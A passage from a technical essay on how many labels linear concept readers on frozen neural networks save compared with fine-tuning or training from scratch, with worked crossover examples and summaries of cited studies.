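Finding four units that suffice for "war train" doesn't show that the concept is located in those four. The network may carry the same information in many other places, and another run could select different units.

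### What success with few labels proves

Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on readers in language models repeats the warning that an accurate reader doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. The warning matters for explaining the network, but not for building a classifier from few labelled examples.

Researchers use control tasks to check whether a reader computes the concept itself. They keep the inputs but replace the concept with meaningless labels. If each picture's label is random, accuracy on new pictures should stay near 50%, however well the reader fits its training pictures. The AlphaZero study uses random concepts this way to check that its readers pick up something specific to the concepts and don't merely separate arbitrary points.

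Abdelwahab and colleagues also applied control tasks to their readers for concepts such as ambition, and concluded that the readers weren't learning the concepts themselves. Another of their results supports this more directly. Readers that received only the representation of a text's final token (a word or part of a word) were close to 50% accurate before any layer had processed the text, and far more accurate afterwards. Both sets of readers were the same kind of classifier, so the layers must have brought information about the rest of the text to that position.

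The AlphaZero study's other control fits the same kind of reader directly to the network's input. If a concept is as easy to read from the chessboard as from the activations, the network has not reduced the number of labels needed. Random labels can't test this, because a reader on raw pixels would fail on them just as badly.

One could also train readers on the same network with its initial random weights. Random layers can help a linear reader a little, because they supply non-linear combinations of pixels that it can't form itself. Only the trained network's advantage over the random one comes from training. Comparing the three train networks partly controls for this. Any benefit from random layers should be present in all three, so it is unlikely to explain why readers recognise reinforced wagons best from network A.

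*Conditional Probing and Usable Information* defends the view that a system knows something exactly when it makes that thing easier to predict. On that view, needing fewer labels to read a concept from a network is evidence that the network has learned the concept.

Description-length probing turns "easier to predict" into a number. Imagine that two people both have the activations for n pictures, but only one of them has the concept labels and wants to send them to the other. She sends them one at a time. Before each label, both train the same reader on the labels sent so far, and a label that the reader already expects costs less to send. The total cost in bits is

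L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(cᵢ | aᵢ, earlier labels),

where cᵢ is the label of picture i, aᵢ its activations, and p the probability that the reader gives to the correct label. Guessing costs one bit per label.

Suppose a reader on activations guesses the first 50 binary labels, at 1 bit each, and then averages 0.2 bits per label. Sending 1,000 labels takes 50 + 950 × 0.2 = 240 bits. A classifier trained from pixels that guesses the first 600 and then also averages 0.2 bits per label takes 600 + 400 × 0.2 = 680 bits. Their description lengths differ by 440 bits, but a comparison of final accuracy would show no difference because both are equally good by the end.

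The total is essentially the area under a learning curve that plots loss instead of accuracy, so it depends on how many labels we include. With 100,000 labels, the same two learners would have totals of about 20,040 and 20,480 bits, a difference of only 2%.

### The reader may have learned something else

None of these controls rules out that a reader is detecting a correlated concept. If most horses in a collection stand on grass, a reader that detects grass will do well on "horse", and it will also pass a test with random labels.

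Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a reader can be when it learns only from such correlations. They trained linear readers for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures each. For each object, they then collected 50 pictures that the reader had wrongly accepted, none of which contained the object, and trained a second reader to tell them from ordinary negatives. When tested on recognising the object itself, the second readers averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the first readers and 50% for guessing. The two readers for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the readers for two related objects, a sink and a toilet.

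The 74% probably overstates the role of the background. The first reader had seen horses, and it chose the pictures for the second. It may have mistakenly chosen some pictures of cows or donkeys, which share real features with horses. The experiment still shows that an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a reader has found the right concept. An accuracy like the 99.5% for reinforced wagons is much stronger evidence, because a substitute would have to agree with the right concept on nearly every test picture.

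With a small training set, it is hard to separate a concept from others that correlate with it. Suppose grass appears in 90% of pictures with horses and 10% of pictures without them. Among 100 labelled pictures, half of them with horses, only about ten show a horse without grass or grass without a horse, and only these distinguish the two concepts. A classifier trained from pixels has the same problem, but a reader also tends to detect whichever concept the frozen network represents more prominently.

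On the train networks, the most prominent substitute for a concept is often the network's own class. As calculated earlier, network A's answer alone would identify empty trains with just over 90% accuracy. A reader that reaches 90% with very few labels may therefore have learned to detect type A trains rather than empty ones. Testing it on war trains, which are type A but not empty, would show which it had learned.

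Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging readers by more than accuracy, for example by whether their answers hold up when the picture is altered and whether the evidence for the concept lies inside the object's outline. Readers that detect a concept regardless of its position, or that use its location during training, were consistently better aligned with the intended concept.

Testing a reader on new kinds of pictures can also show that it has learned a substitute for the concept, because correlations often differ between collections. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the choice of labelled collection among the factors researchers tend to neglect. Konz and colleagues first trained their readers on Broden, a collection of pictures with detailed concept labels, but the readers didn't work well on arbitrary ImageNet pictures.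 They then built their own training sets from ImageNet.

Chyung and colleagues had more success moving readers from Broden to another collection, but they used a less demanding test. A small decision tree used the readers' outputs to predict whether a network would classify a picture as a flower, dog, car or person, and it agreed with the network on 91% of pictures. The tree treats "wheel" as a sign of a car, and "eyebrow" without "wheel" as a sign of a person. It could do almost as well with a "wheel" reader that had actually learned to detect roads, so the 91% agreement doesn't establish that the readers still detected their concepts in the new pictures.

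## When does more data remove the advantage?

A concept reader usually improves quickly and then levels off, because it can use only the frozen layer's output. A classifier trained from pixels improves more slowly, but it can adjust all its weights to suit the concept, so with enough labels it may become more accurate than the reader. The number of labels this takes depends mostly on how much error the reader would still have however many labels it got.

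### What sets the floor

We can split a reader's expected error with n labels into four parts:

error(n) = E_pixels + (E_activations − E_pixels) + (E_reader − E_activations) + (error(n) − E_reader).

E_pixels is the lowest error that any classifier could reach from the pictures, and E_activations is the lowest that any could reach from the activations. E_reader is the lowest error that the chosen kind of reader, such as a linear one, could reach from the activations. More labels can bring the reader's error down towards E_reader, but not below it.

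The difference E_activations − E_pixels is the extra error caused by information that the frozen layer has lost. For example, a perfect network A gives the same final output for war trains and empty trains, so any reader that uses only this output to distinguish them will be wrong half the time on a balanced test set.

The difference E_reader − E_activations is the extra error that arises because the reader can't use some of the information the layer still holds. In the earlier example of a circle in "exactly one of the two" wagons, a linear reader can get at most three of the four combinations right. If all four are equally common, its error never falls below 25%, while a small neural network can get them all right. A more flexible reader can therefore lower this second kind of floor, but it doesn't help with the war trains.

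Classifiers trained from pixels also have an error floor. If the generator leaves out the pixels that would show a circle, no classifier can recover them.

The two causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered tiny areas in half of a large set of chest X-rays. One alteration added a dot with a radius of one or two pixels to an image 1,024 pixels wide. They trained linear readers on five frozen vision transformers to tell altered X-rays from unaltered ones. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and produces a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list for the whole image.

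Readers on the summary list performed at or near chance, with an AUC between 0.500 and 0.524. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain this, since the readers for one of the three X-ray collections had about 50,000 training images. Readers that received only the patches touching the altered area had an AUC close to 1.0, although the activations came from the same pass through the network.

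The network therefore kept the information in its patches, and the summary either lost it or stored it in a form that linear readers can't use. Muthyala and colleagues describe the information as discarded, but they tested only linear readers. The patch readers also had extra information, because someone had to specify which patches to use.

The floor therefore depends on which activations a researcher reads, so a floor measured on one list of activations may not apply to the whole network. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.605 for the best linear reader on a frozen network and 0.840 after fine-tuning. The lower score may not apply to the whole network either, because the readers received activations averaged over the whole scan region, which can obscure a small lesion.

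### A worked crossover

Suppose a reader's error with n labels is 0.03 + 0.6/√n, and the error of a classifier trained from pixels is 3/√n. These formulas are invented, but they have the shape described above. As n grows, the reader's error approaches 3%, while the classifier's approaches zero.

| Labels | Reader's error | Error of classifier trained from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 30.0% |
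| 400 | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| 1,600 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 6,400 | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 25,600 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 102,400 | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The curves cross at 6,400 labels. To find the label ratio at an error e, we solve each formula for n and divide:

label ratio = (3/e)² ÷ (0.6/(e − 0.03))² = 25·(1 − 0.03/e)².

This gives a ratio of 6.25 at 6% error, 4 at 5% and 1 at 3.75%. At 2% the ratio is undefined, because more labels can't bring the reader's error below 3%. Without that floor, the ratio would be 25 at every error level, so the floor causes the entire decline in the saving.

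The concept reader is still improving when the classifier trained from raw data overtakes it. Its error falls from 4.5% at 1,600 labels to 3.75% at 6,400, so its learning curve alone does not show that it has fallen behind.

More generally, if the reader's error is b + r/√n and the classifier's is d + c/√n, the crossover is at

n = ((c − r)/(b − d))²,

provided c is greater than r and b is greater than d. If the classifier's floor d is as high as the reader's floor b, it never overtakes. Otherwise the gap between the floors matters a great deal. Lowering the reader's floor from 3% to 1.5% moves the crossover from 6,400 to 25,600 labels. Making the reader learn twice as fast, with r = 0.3 instead of 0.6, moves it only to 8,100.

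A more flexible reader often has a lower error floor but needs more labels to get near it. If its error is 0.01 + 1.2/√n, it does worse than the simple reader below 900 labels and better above, and the classifier trained from pixels needs 32,400 labels to match it. With 200 labels, the simple reader is the better choice, even though its floor is three times as high.

Better frozen networks should also move the crossover to a larger number of labels. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained networks on up to two billion captioned images and found that the performance of linear readers follows a power law in the scale of that training. For classifying ImageNet pictures without labelled examples, they estimated that error is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.11, so ten times as much computation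 removes about 22% of the errors. If a reader's error floor fell by the same proportion, the crossover in the example would move from 6,400 to about 10,600 labels.

For freight wagons in the train pictures, a classifier trained from pixels probably catches up with the concept readers at between 1,000 and 25,000 labels. This assumes that the readers' errors stay near the 3% to 6% measured with 1,000 labels, and that training from pixels works as well for freight wagons as it did for the frozen networks' own classes.

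### Frozen networks with more labels

*Exploring the Efficacy of Transfer Learning in Mining Image-Based Software Artifacts* (Best, Ott and Linstead, 2020) compared a classifier built on a frozen network with one trained from pixels, using diagrams that programmers draw to plan software. Both classifiers had to distinguish class diagrams, which contain boxes of text, from sequence diagrams, which have long vertical lines. The first used a frozen VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on over a million photographs, and trained only a new last layer. The second had four convolutional layers and about 2.3 million weights.

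| Labelled diagrams | Frozen VGG-16 | Small network trained from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | about 80% | about 52% |
| 3,600 | about 90% | about 90% |

The small network closed the gap but did not overtake the frozen network. Best and colleagues say the frozen network's final accuracy was higher, though they describe both as about 90%. They couldn't have extended the balanced curve much further, because their collection has only 2,040 sequence diagrams.

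The gap at 100 diagrams may be partly due to short training. Each network trained for at least five passes through the data and stopped after five passes without improvement. With 100 diagrams, that could mean very few adjustments to the weights. A third network in the study makes this explanation more plausible. It was VGG-16 with the same pretrained weights, but all of them could change during training, and it stayed near 50% even with 3,600 diagrams. Best and colleagues attribute this to its 14.7 million weights. But the frozen version reached about 90% from the same starting weights, so a problem with the training itself seems more likely. The same training settings may also have held back the small network.

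In an experiment with handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues found that a classifier did better on a network's activations than on pixels with few labels, but worse with many. The network, trained to reconstruct digits, compressed each 784-pixel picture into a code of eight numbers. With 60 labels, the classifier's loss was 0.70 on the code and 1.54 on the pixels. With 31,936 labels, it was 0.13 on the code and 0.10 on the pixels.

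The classifier had two hidden layers of 512 units in both cases, so an inflexible reader is probably not why the code did poorly with the most labels. The code's eight numbers can probably describe the general shape of a digit but lose details such as the small gap that distinguishes some 4s from 9s. The activations from the network trained on photographs, with 784 numbers per digit, still gave better results than pixels at 31,936 labels. A convolutional network trained from pixels would probably have overtaken the code with fewer labels, and it might have overtaken these activations too.

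They also constructed a case where a crossing is certain. Each input is a list of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One learner receives the correct label, flipped with probability α, so it is right with probability 1 − α from the start and never improves. The other learner receives the raw bits. Each labelled example gives it one equation about the secret positions, and d independent equations are enough to find them exactly.

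With d = 100 and α = 0.1, the learner with the noisy answer is always 90% accurate. The learner with the raw bits does hardly better than guessing after 90 examples, but after 110 the chance that it hasn't found the rule is below one in a thousand. The crossover therefore comes with almost no warning, whereas a smooth curve like the one in the worked example gives some.

More data can also change the ranking of layers within a single network. When Whitney and colleagues trained readers to identify parts of speech from the language model ELMo, the lowest layer had the smallest total loss over the first 461 examples. With 474,838 examples, its loss was 0.17, about twice that of the two higher layers (0.08 and 0.09). ELMo's lowest layer represents each word without its context, so a reader trained on that layer can't distinguish the noun "run" from the verb. But it can quickly learn the usual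 part of speech for common words, which may explain the layer's early lead.

### A floor that 400,000 labels did not remove

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, rendered pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars. They trained networks on the pictures without labels, using four different methods, then froze the networks and fitted linear readers with all the available labels. On the hardest dataset, which had varied textures, colours, viewpoints and lighting, the best reader was 74.5% accurate with about 408,000 labelled pictures. The same kind of network was 91.5% accurate after ordinary training with labels.

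Ordinary training beat the best reader on all eight datasets, by between 1.3 and 18.8 percentage points. If the readers led with few labels, ordinary training must have overtaken them on every dataset. Newell and Deng don't report linear readers at small sizes, but they did test networks with some blocks of layers frozen and the rest fine-tuned. Some freezing worked better than fine-tuning everything with 100 to 250 labels, but the fully fine-tuned networks always reached the highest accuracy overall.

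With all three blocks frozen in this test, two dense layers remained for training, which is a little more flexible than a linear reader. The frozen networks still did worse, which suggests that lost information causes the floor, although a much more flexible reader might have recovered some of it.

A reader's error doesn't always level off as high as 25%. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports a macro F1 score of 91.5% (an average over categories of sea life) for a linear reader on DINOv3, a large network trained on photographs without labels. With eight labelled pictures per category, the reader scored 0.762 for octopuses, slightly above the 0.750 of a ConvNeXt network trained on the full set. However, the test set had only ten octopuses. ConvNeXt networks also often start from pretrained weights, so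 this one may not have been trained from raw pixels.

Pretraining also still helped with thousands of labelled satellite images. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pretrained networks on ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports and data centres, using both linear readers on frozen networks and fine-tuning. The full training set had roughly 13,000 images. The best pretrained network reached a macro F1 score of 57.9%, compared with 39.2% for a convolutional network trained from scratch.

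All of these networks trained for 25 passes through the images, which may have been too few for the one trained from scratch. One pretrained network had also learned from labelled images of eight of the ten kinds of infrastructure, so part of the saving may come from earlier labels for nearly the same task.

### With fine-tuning, the curves often meet instead

Most studies that extend their learning curves to large amounts of labelled data fine-tuned the network instead of freezing it. Fine-tuning can change the layers that lost information, so it removes the limit that freezing puts on accuracy. One would therefore expect the fine-tuned network and the classifier trained from raw data to reach similar accuracy given enough examples.

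In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) found roughly this for object detection, which means finding each object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. They compared two networks of the same design, one pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, the other trained from scratch. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100.

| Training photographs | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
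|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |

The advantage disappears somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 photographs. For the smaller sets, He and colleagues chose settings to suit the pretrained network. When they searched for better settings for the network trained from scratch on 1,000 photographs, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pretrained network's 9.9.

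These counts can't be carried over to concept readers, because each photograph in this collection has about seven labelled objects, each with a box and a category. Counted in labelled objects, the advantage disappears between about 24,500 and 70,000. This may explain an apparent exception in another collection, PASCAL VOC, where 15,000 photographs were not enough for the network trained from scratch to catch up (it scored 77.6, against 82.7 for the pretrained network). Those photographs have only 2.3 labelled objects each, or about 34,500 in total, which is within the same range. Kaiming He and colleagues also suspect that the smaller number of objects and categories is the reason.

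The advantage also depends on training time. With 118,000 photographs and the shortest training schedule, the pretrained network led the one trained from scratch by 40.3 to 36.8. With a schedule three times as long, the lead disappeared. Someone who tested only the shortest schedule would have wrongly concluded that 118,000 photographs were too few to remove the advantage.

When the score counted only boxes that closely matched the object, the network trained from scratch was slightly better, by 1.0 point for one network size and 0.8 for another. Pretraining on classifying whole pictures does little to make a network keep exact positions. This resembles the effect of a frozen layer, though fine-tuning can undo most of it.

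In their own fine-tuning experiments, Newell and Deng measured the saving in labels directly. If a fine-tuned network has n labels and a network trained from scratch needs n̂ labels for the same accuracy, they define the utility of pretraining as

U(n) = n̂/n − 1.

Newell and Deng measure the utility of pretraining as the label ratio minus one. If a fine-tuned network has 100 labels and a network trained from scratch needs 500 to match it, the utility is 4. Utility was high with few labels and approached zero as labels increased. In most cases, the saving disappeared while both networks were still improving. Newell and Deng infer that pretraining mainly prevents overfitting, which stops being a problem when there are enough labels.

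The advantage also shrinks on ordinary photographs. *Selfie* (2019), a method for pretraining on images without labels, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.4 percentage points with 20% of the labels (around 256,000, or about 256 for each of the 1,000 classes) and by 0.1 with all of them. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) found that pretraining, with or without labels, helped less as the labelled set grew. Self-training remained useful. It trains a network on the labelled pictures, uses that network to label others, and then trains on both sets.

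Fine-tuning results are a poor guide to how well a frozen network would do. In Newell and Deng's study, one training method gave the best linear readers of frozen activations on the hardest dataset, but it was consistently less useful for fine-tuning than two others. One of those two trained the network to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, and a linear reader on its frozen activations was only 32.9% accurate on that dataset.

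### How fast does the saving shrink?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula to the saving. They pretrained language models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models trained on Python alone. Their unit is a character of code, not a label, but the comparison is again horizontal. They asked how much extra Python a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the answer was close to

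D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N the number of weights in the model and k a constant. Dividing by D_F gives the factor by which pretraining multiplies the data, which is close to a label ratio when D_T is much larger than D_F. It shrinks as D_F^(−0.82). With ten times as much Python, pretraining is worth about 1.5 times as many extra characters, but the multiplier falls to between a sixth and a seventh of its former value. One model with 40 million weights had a multiplier of about 1,000 at 300,000 characters. By the formula, it would be about 150 at 3 million.

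With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, which had about a million weights, reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", because the pretrained weights seem to be a bad starting point that the model has trouble recovering from. Models trained from scratch can therefore overtake pretrained ones even when no weights are frozen. However, Hernandez and colleagues note that they tuned their training settings for models trained from scratch, and that better settings might remove the effect.

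A different formula leads to a different conclusion about the multiplier. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses

loss = (G + A·p^(−s))·f^(−t) + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining data plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. Without pretraining, p = 1 and the bracket equals G + A. If f₁ is the data a pretrained model uses and f₂ the data another model needs to reach the same loss, then

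f₂/f₁ = ((G + A)/(G + A·p^(−s)))^(1/t).

The right-hand side doesn't contain f₁, so the saving stays the same however much fine-tuning data there is. For example, if G = A, t = 0.5 and pretraining data is plentiful, the model without pretraining always needs about four times as much data. The two models also approach the same final loss E, so neither overtakes the other.

Both formulas describe models whose weights all keep changing during training. A reader on a frozen network would usually have a higher final loss than a classifier trained from pixels. As in the worked example, that difference is enough to make an otherwise constant saving shrink and eventually reverse.

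### Estimating the floor from a few labels

Someone who has a few hundred labels and could buy more would like to know whether the reader is close to its floor. If its error follows b + r/√n, quadrupling the labels halves the second term, and therefore

b = 2·error(4n) − error(n).

In the worked example, the reader's error is 6% with 400 labels and 4.5% with 1,600, which gives the correct error floor of 3%. The same calculation gives a floor of zero for the classifier trained from pixels. Together, the two estimates predict the crossover at 6,400 labels.

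Real measurements are less accurate. If the two measurements are independent and each has the standard error of about 0.7 points calculated earlier for 1,000 test pictures, the estimated floor has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A true floor of 3% could easily be estimated as 1.5% or 4.5%. The predicted crossover could then fall anywhere from about 2,800 to 25,600 labels, even if everything else were known exactly. Averaging over repeated draws of the training set and using more test pictures would both reduce this error. The calculation also assumes that the error rate falls as 1/√n, which may not hold.

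Very small experiments can rank two methods in the wrong order. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compared a linear reader that used 512 activations from a layer with a predictor that used a single number. Both predicted physical properties, such as balance, in a model that generates movements. In a pilot study with 64 examples, 12 of them held out for testing, the single number scored higher on balance (0.832 against 0.814). Larger experiments reversed the result. The accuracy of the single number barely depended on the amount of training data, and the reader with 512 activations overtook it somewhere between 52 and 100 training examples.

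Neither method in that study learned from raw data, but the same thing can happen when a reader is compared with a classifier trained from pixels. A lead that has stopped shrinking as examples are added is better evidence of a lasting advantage than a larger lead measured at a single size. For a property of jumps, the layer's lead over another rival was 0.113 with 50 examples, 0.076 with 100 and 0.075 with 186. However, 186 examples are far too few to rule out a crossover at several thousand.

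## Is a network trained from scratch the right rival?

The right rival depends on what the concept reader is for. Someone who wants to know what a network represents has to read that network's activations, even if another method needs fewer labels. But someone who only wants to know which pictures show a passenger car can use any method, and fine-tuning the network is an obvious alternative to freezing it.

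### Explaining a network or labelling pictures

Suppose we want to know whether network A represents open-roofed wagons. We could unfreeze a copy of it and continue training on 1,000 labelled pictures. The copy might well learn to recognise open roofs, but we couldn't conclude that network A represents them, because the training changed the copy's weights. Training a classifier from pixels doesn't help either, because we could use it to identify pictures of open-roofed wagons but not to find out whether network A's activations contain that information.

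Most people who train readers ask this kind of question. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, say that researchers usually use linear readers for interpretability or to judge the quality of a network's features. For these researchers, as for de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, the comparison with training from scratch is a way to check how many labelled examples a reader needs.

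For someone who only wants labels, the frozen network is just a source of useful weights. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights and can also repair layers that have lost information about the concept. Neither study on the train pictures included a fine-tuned network, so their results don't show that a reader is the method that needs the fewest labelled examples to label trains.

### Readers and fine-tuning with 1,000 labels

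*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) compared all three methods on 19 image tasks, using 1,000 labelled pictures per task. Seven "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs of subjects such as flowers, pets or house numbers. Four "specialized" tasks use satellite or medical images. Eight "structured" tasks involve predicting properties such as the number of objects or the position of a shape, mostly in computer-generated scenes.

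The pretrained network was a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies, calculated from the published results for each task.

| Tasks | Linear reader | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 66.2% | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| Specialized | 77.8% | 82.2% | 65.8% |
| Structured | 38.6% | 51.1% | 43.6% |
| All 19 | 57.1% | 65.6% | 42.1% |

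Fine-tuning beat the reader by 8.5 points overall. Zhai and colleagues conclude that nobody would choose a linear reader in practice unless their infrastructure required it.

On ordinary photographs, most of the gap between the reader and the fine-tuned network comes from house numbers, where the reader scored 50.5% and the fine-tuned network 86.3%. On the other six tasks, the reader averaged 68.9% and the fine-tuned network 70.3%, with the reader slightly ahead on two. For pet breeds, the reader reached 87.7%, compared with 89.1% for fine-tuning and 13.3% for training from scratch. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so the frozen network had already been trained on much of what this task required.

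On the structured tasks, the reader did worse than a network trained from scratch. The largest gap was in locating a simple shape, where the reader scored 42.7% and the network trained from scratch scored 87.9%. Recognising a dog wherever it stands doesn't require its exact position, so a network trained to do that may not keep this information. Here the label ratio is already below 1 with 1,000 labels, which fits the concern that readers do worse on concepts that aren't relevant to the frozen network's task.

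Detecting cancer in microscope images of tissue was the only task with a yes-or-no answer, which makes it the closest to concept reading. The linear reader scored 81.1%, the fine-tuned network 79.7% and the network trained from scratch 73.5%. One task is not enough to show that readers do better on yes-or-no questions in general. But many of the other tasks had far fewer labels per class, so the averages may be a poor guide to results for a concept with 500 positive and 500 negative examples.

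The comparison may also understate what readers can do. The linear readers were trained with the same few settings as fine-tuning, apparently without a penalty on large weights. In the 2025 study of concept readers, regularised readers did better. The linear readers also used only the end of the network, and an earlier layer might have kept more information about position.

The researchers also used more than 1,000 labels. To reduce noise, they chose these settings with each task's ordinary validation set, which they admit is somewhat unrealistic.

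Networks trained from scratch gained most from better settings. When the researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings for each task, including longer training and altered copies of the pictures, the average score for training from scratch rose from 42.1% to 59.2%. Fine-tuning rose from 65.6% to 71.2%. The 17-point gain for training from scratch is larger than the reader's 15-point lead over it in the table. The readers didn't get the same search, so we can't tell which would have done better if both had.

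With each task's full dataset, the lightly tuned network trained from scratch overtook the reader, 75.4% to 73.6%, while fine-tuning reached 89.7%. The reader still beat the network trained from scratch on every natural task except house numbers.

With very few labels, a linear reader on a frozen network can do better than fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues that supports this, though fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. For a yes-or-no concept, that would be about 60 labels. Applying this number to the trains would be risky because it comes from tasks with many classes and from other networks.

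More recent results vary just as much. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the kidney scans, while eight labels were enough for a linear reader to recognise octopuses fairly well in the underwater photographs.

### When the new pictures look different

Fine-tuning usually wins when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Kumar and colleagues tested cases where they don't. In one test, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. In another, they trained a network to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, then showed it brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracies over six training collections and ten shifted test sets.

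| Method | Similar pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reader | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Reader first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The reader did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the original closely. The training sets had from 20,000 to more than a million pictures, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the reader's lead.

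A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage good features. Suppose the correct answer for a picture is x₁ + x₂, and the network predicts

v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where pretraining has already found the ideal values b₁ = b₂ = 1. Only the final weight v is missing, and it starts at zero. In all the training pictures, x₂ happens to be zero.

A reader changes only v. It ends with v = 1, which is correct for every picture, including new ones where x₂ isn't zero.

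Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. It can't change b₂, because b₂ has no effect on the prediction when x₂ is zero. If the training steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. The network then predicts

x₁ + 0.786·x₂.

This is perfect on the training pictures but gives x₂ about 21% too little weight on new ones. Validation pictures from the same collection wouldn't reveal the error either.

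If we train the reader first, fine-tuning starts from v = 1. There is no error left to correct, so b₁ stays where it is. In real networks the features are never perfect and fine-tuning still changes them, but much less. In the experiment with bears and other animals, the activations moved about 20 times less when the researchers trained a reader first.

The two-step method needs no additional labels, and it was the most accurate on average for both kinds of test picture. For someone who only wants predicted labels, it is probably a better default than either freezing or fine-tuning alone. A few hundred training labels may be too few for the second step, since all of these experiments used at least 20,000.

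The reader's lead also depends on good features. With an older and weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning did better even on shifted pictures.

### A case where freezing fails

The theorems that favour frozen networks assume that all tasks share the same features. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) constructs a case where tasks share features only approximately and frozen features do not reduce the number of labels needed.

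In its simplest form, each input consists of one number z that varies a lot and d − 1 numbers that vary little. The answer in every task is

±z ± s + noise,

where s is a weighted sum of the d − 1 small numbers. The weights in s are the same for all tasks, but the signs differ. The variance of z is 1 and that of s is ½.

Suppose pretraining can learn only one feature, which is then used for every task. Leaving out s gives an average squared error of ½ and leaving out z gives 1, so pretraining keeps z. Keeping s would save more labels, because its d − 1 weights are hard to learn and a frozen z doesn't help a learner find them. Any learner can find z easily, since it is one of the inputs.

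Chua and colleagues prove that the worst-case error on a new task with n labels is then at least of the order of

σ²·d/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ordinary regression on the raw inputs achieves the same rate without any pretraining. The result holds even with unlimited pretraining tasks and unlimited labels for each.

The alternative lets each pretraining task change the shared feature slightly. Adding z to the feature takes only a small change in the weights, while adding s would take a large one because its inputs vary so little. Pretraining therefore stores s in the shared feature, and each task adds z separately. If n is about as large as d, the error on a new task is at most on the order of σ/√n.

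If d = 10,000 and σ = 1, and we ignore the constants, the error with 10,000 labels is about 1 for the frozen feature and 0.01 for the adaptable one. The frozen feature would need about a million labels, 100 times as many, to reach 0.01. In simulations with 1,000 pretraining tasks, the frozen method did miss the shared features, and the difference in error grew as d and n increased together.

The lower bound also applies if someone takes the frozen feature and fine-tunes it on the new task, so this result doesn't prove that fine-tuning beats freezing. The saving comes from pretraining the network in a way that allows for later changes. An ordinary network that learned to recognise type A trains hasn't been pretrained this way, so fine-tuning it might not bring the same saving.

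The failure also depends on having too few features. If pretraining could keep two features in this example, it would keep both z and s, and a reader would need few labels. Networks with thousands of activations are less likely to lose a useful feature entirely for lack of room. The construction shows that plentiful pretraining data doesn't guarantee useful frozen features, but it is weak evidence that readers on real networks fail for this reason.

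### How strong is a well-tuned network trained from scratch?

A weak rival can make any pretrained network look good. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting by comparing large pretrained models with models that learned only from each task's labelled data.

For genomics and satellite images, the networks trained from scratch began as standard convolutional networks. An automatic search determined the size of the filters and the spacing between each filter's inputs, and a second search determined the training settings. The table gives average scores over 18 genomics tasks and nine satellite tasks.

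| Model | Genomics | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained model, fine-tuned | 0.725 | 78.8% |
| Standard wide ResNet, from scratch | 0.694 | 74.0% |
| Network from the automatic search, from scratch | 0.761 | 77.9% |

On satellite images, the searches gained 3.9 points over the standard network and came within 0.9 points of the best pretrained model. A comparison with the standard network alone would have put the advantage of pretraining at 4.8 points, about five times as large. In genomics, the same comparison would have reversed the ranking.

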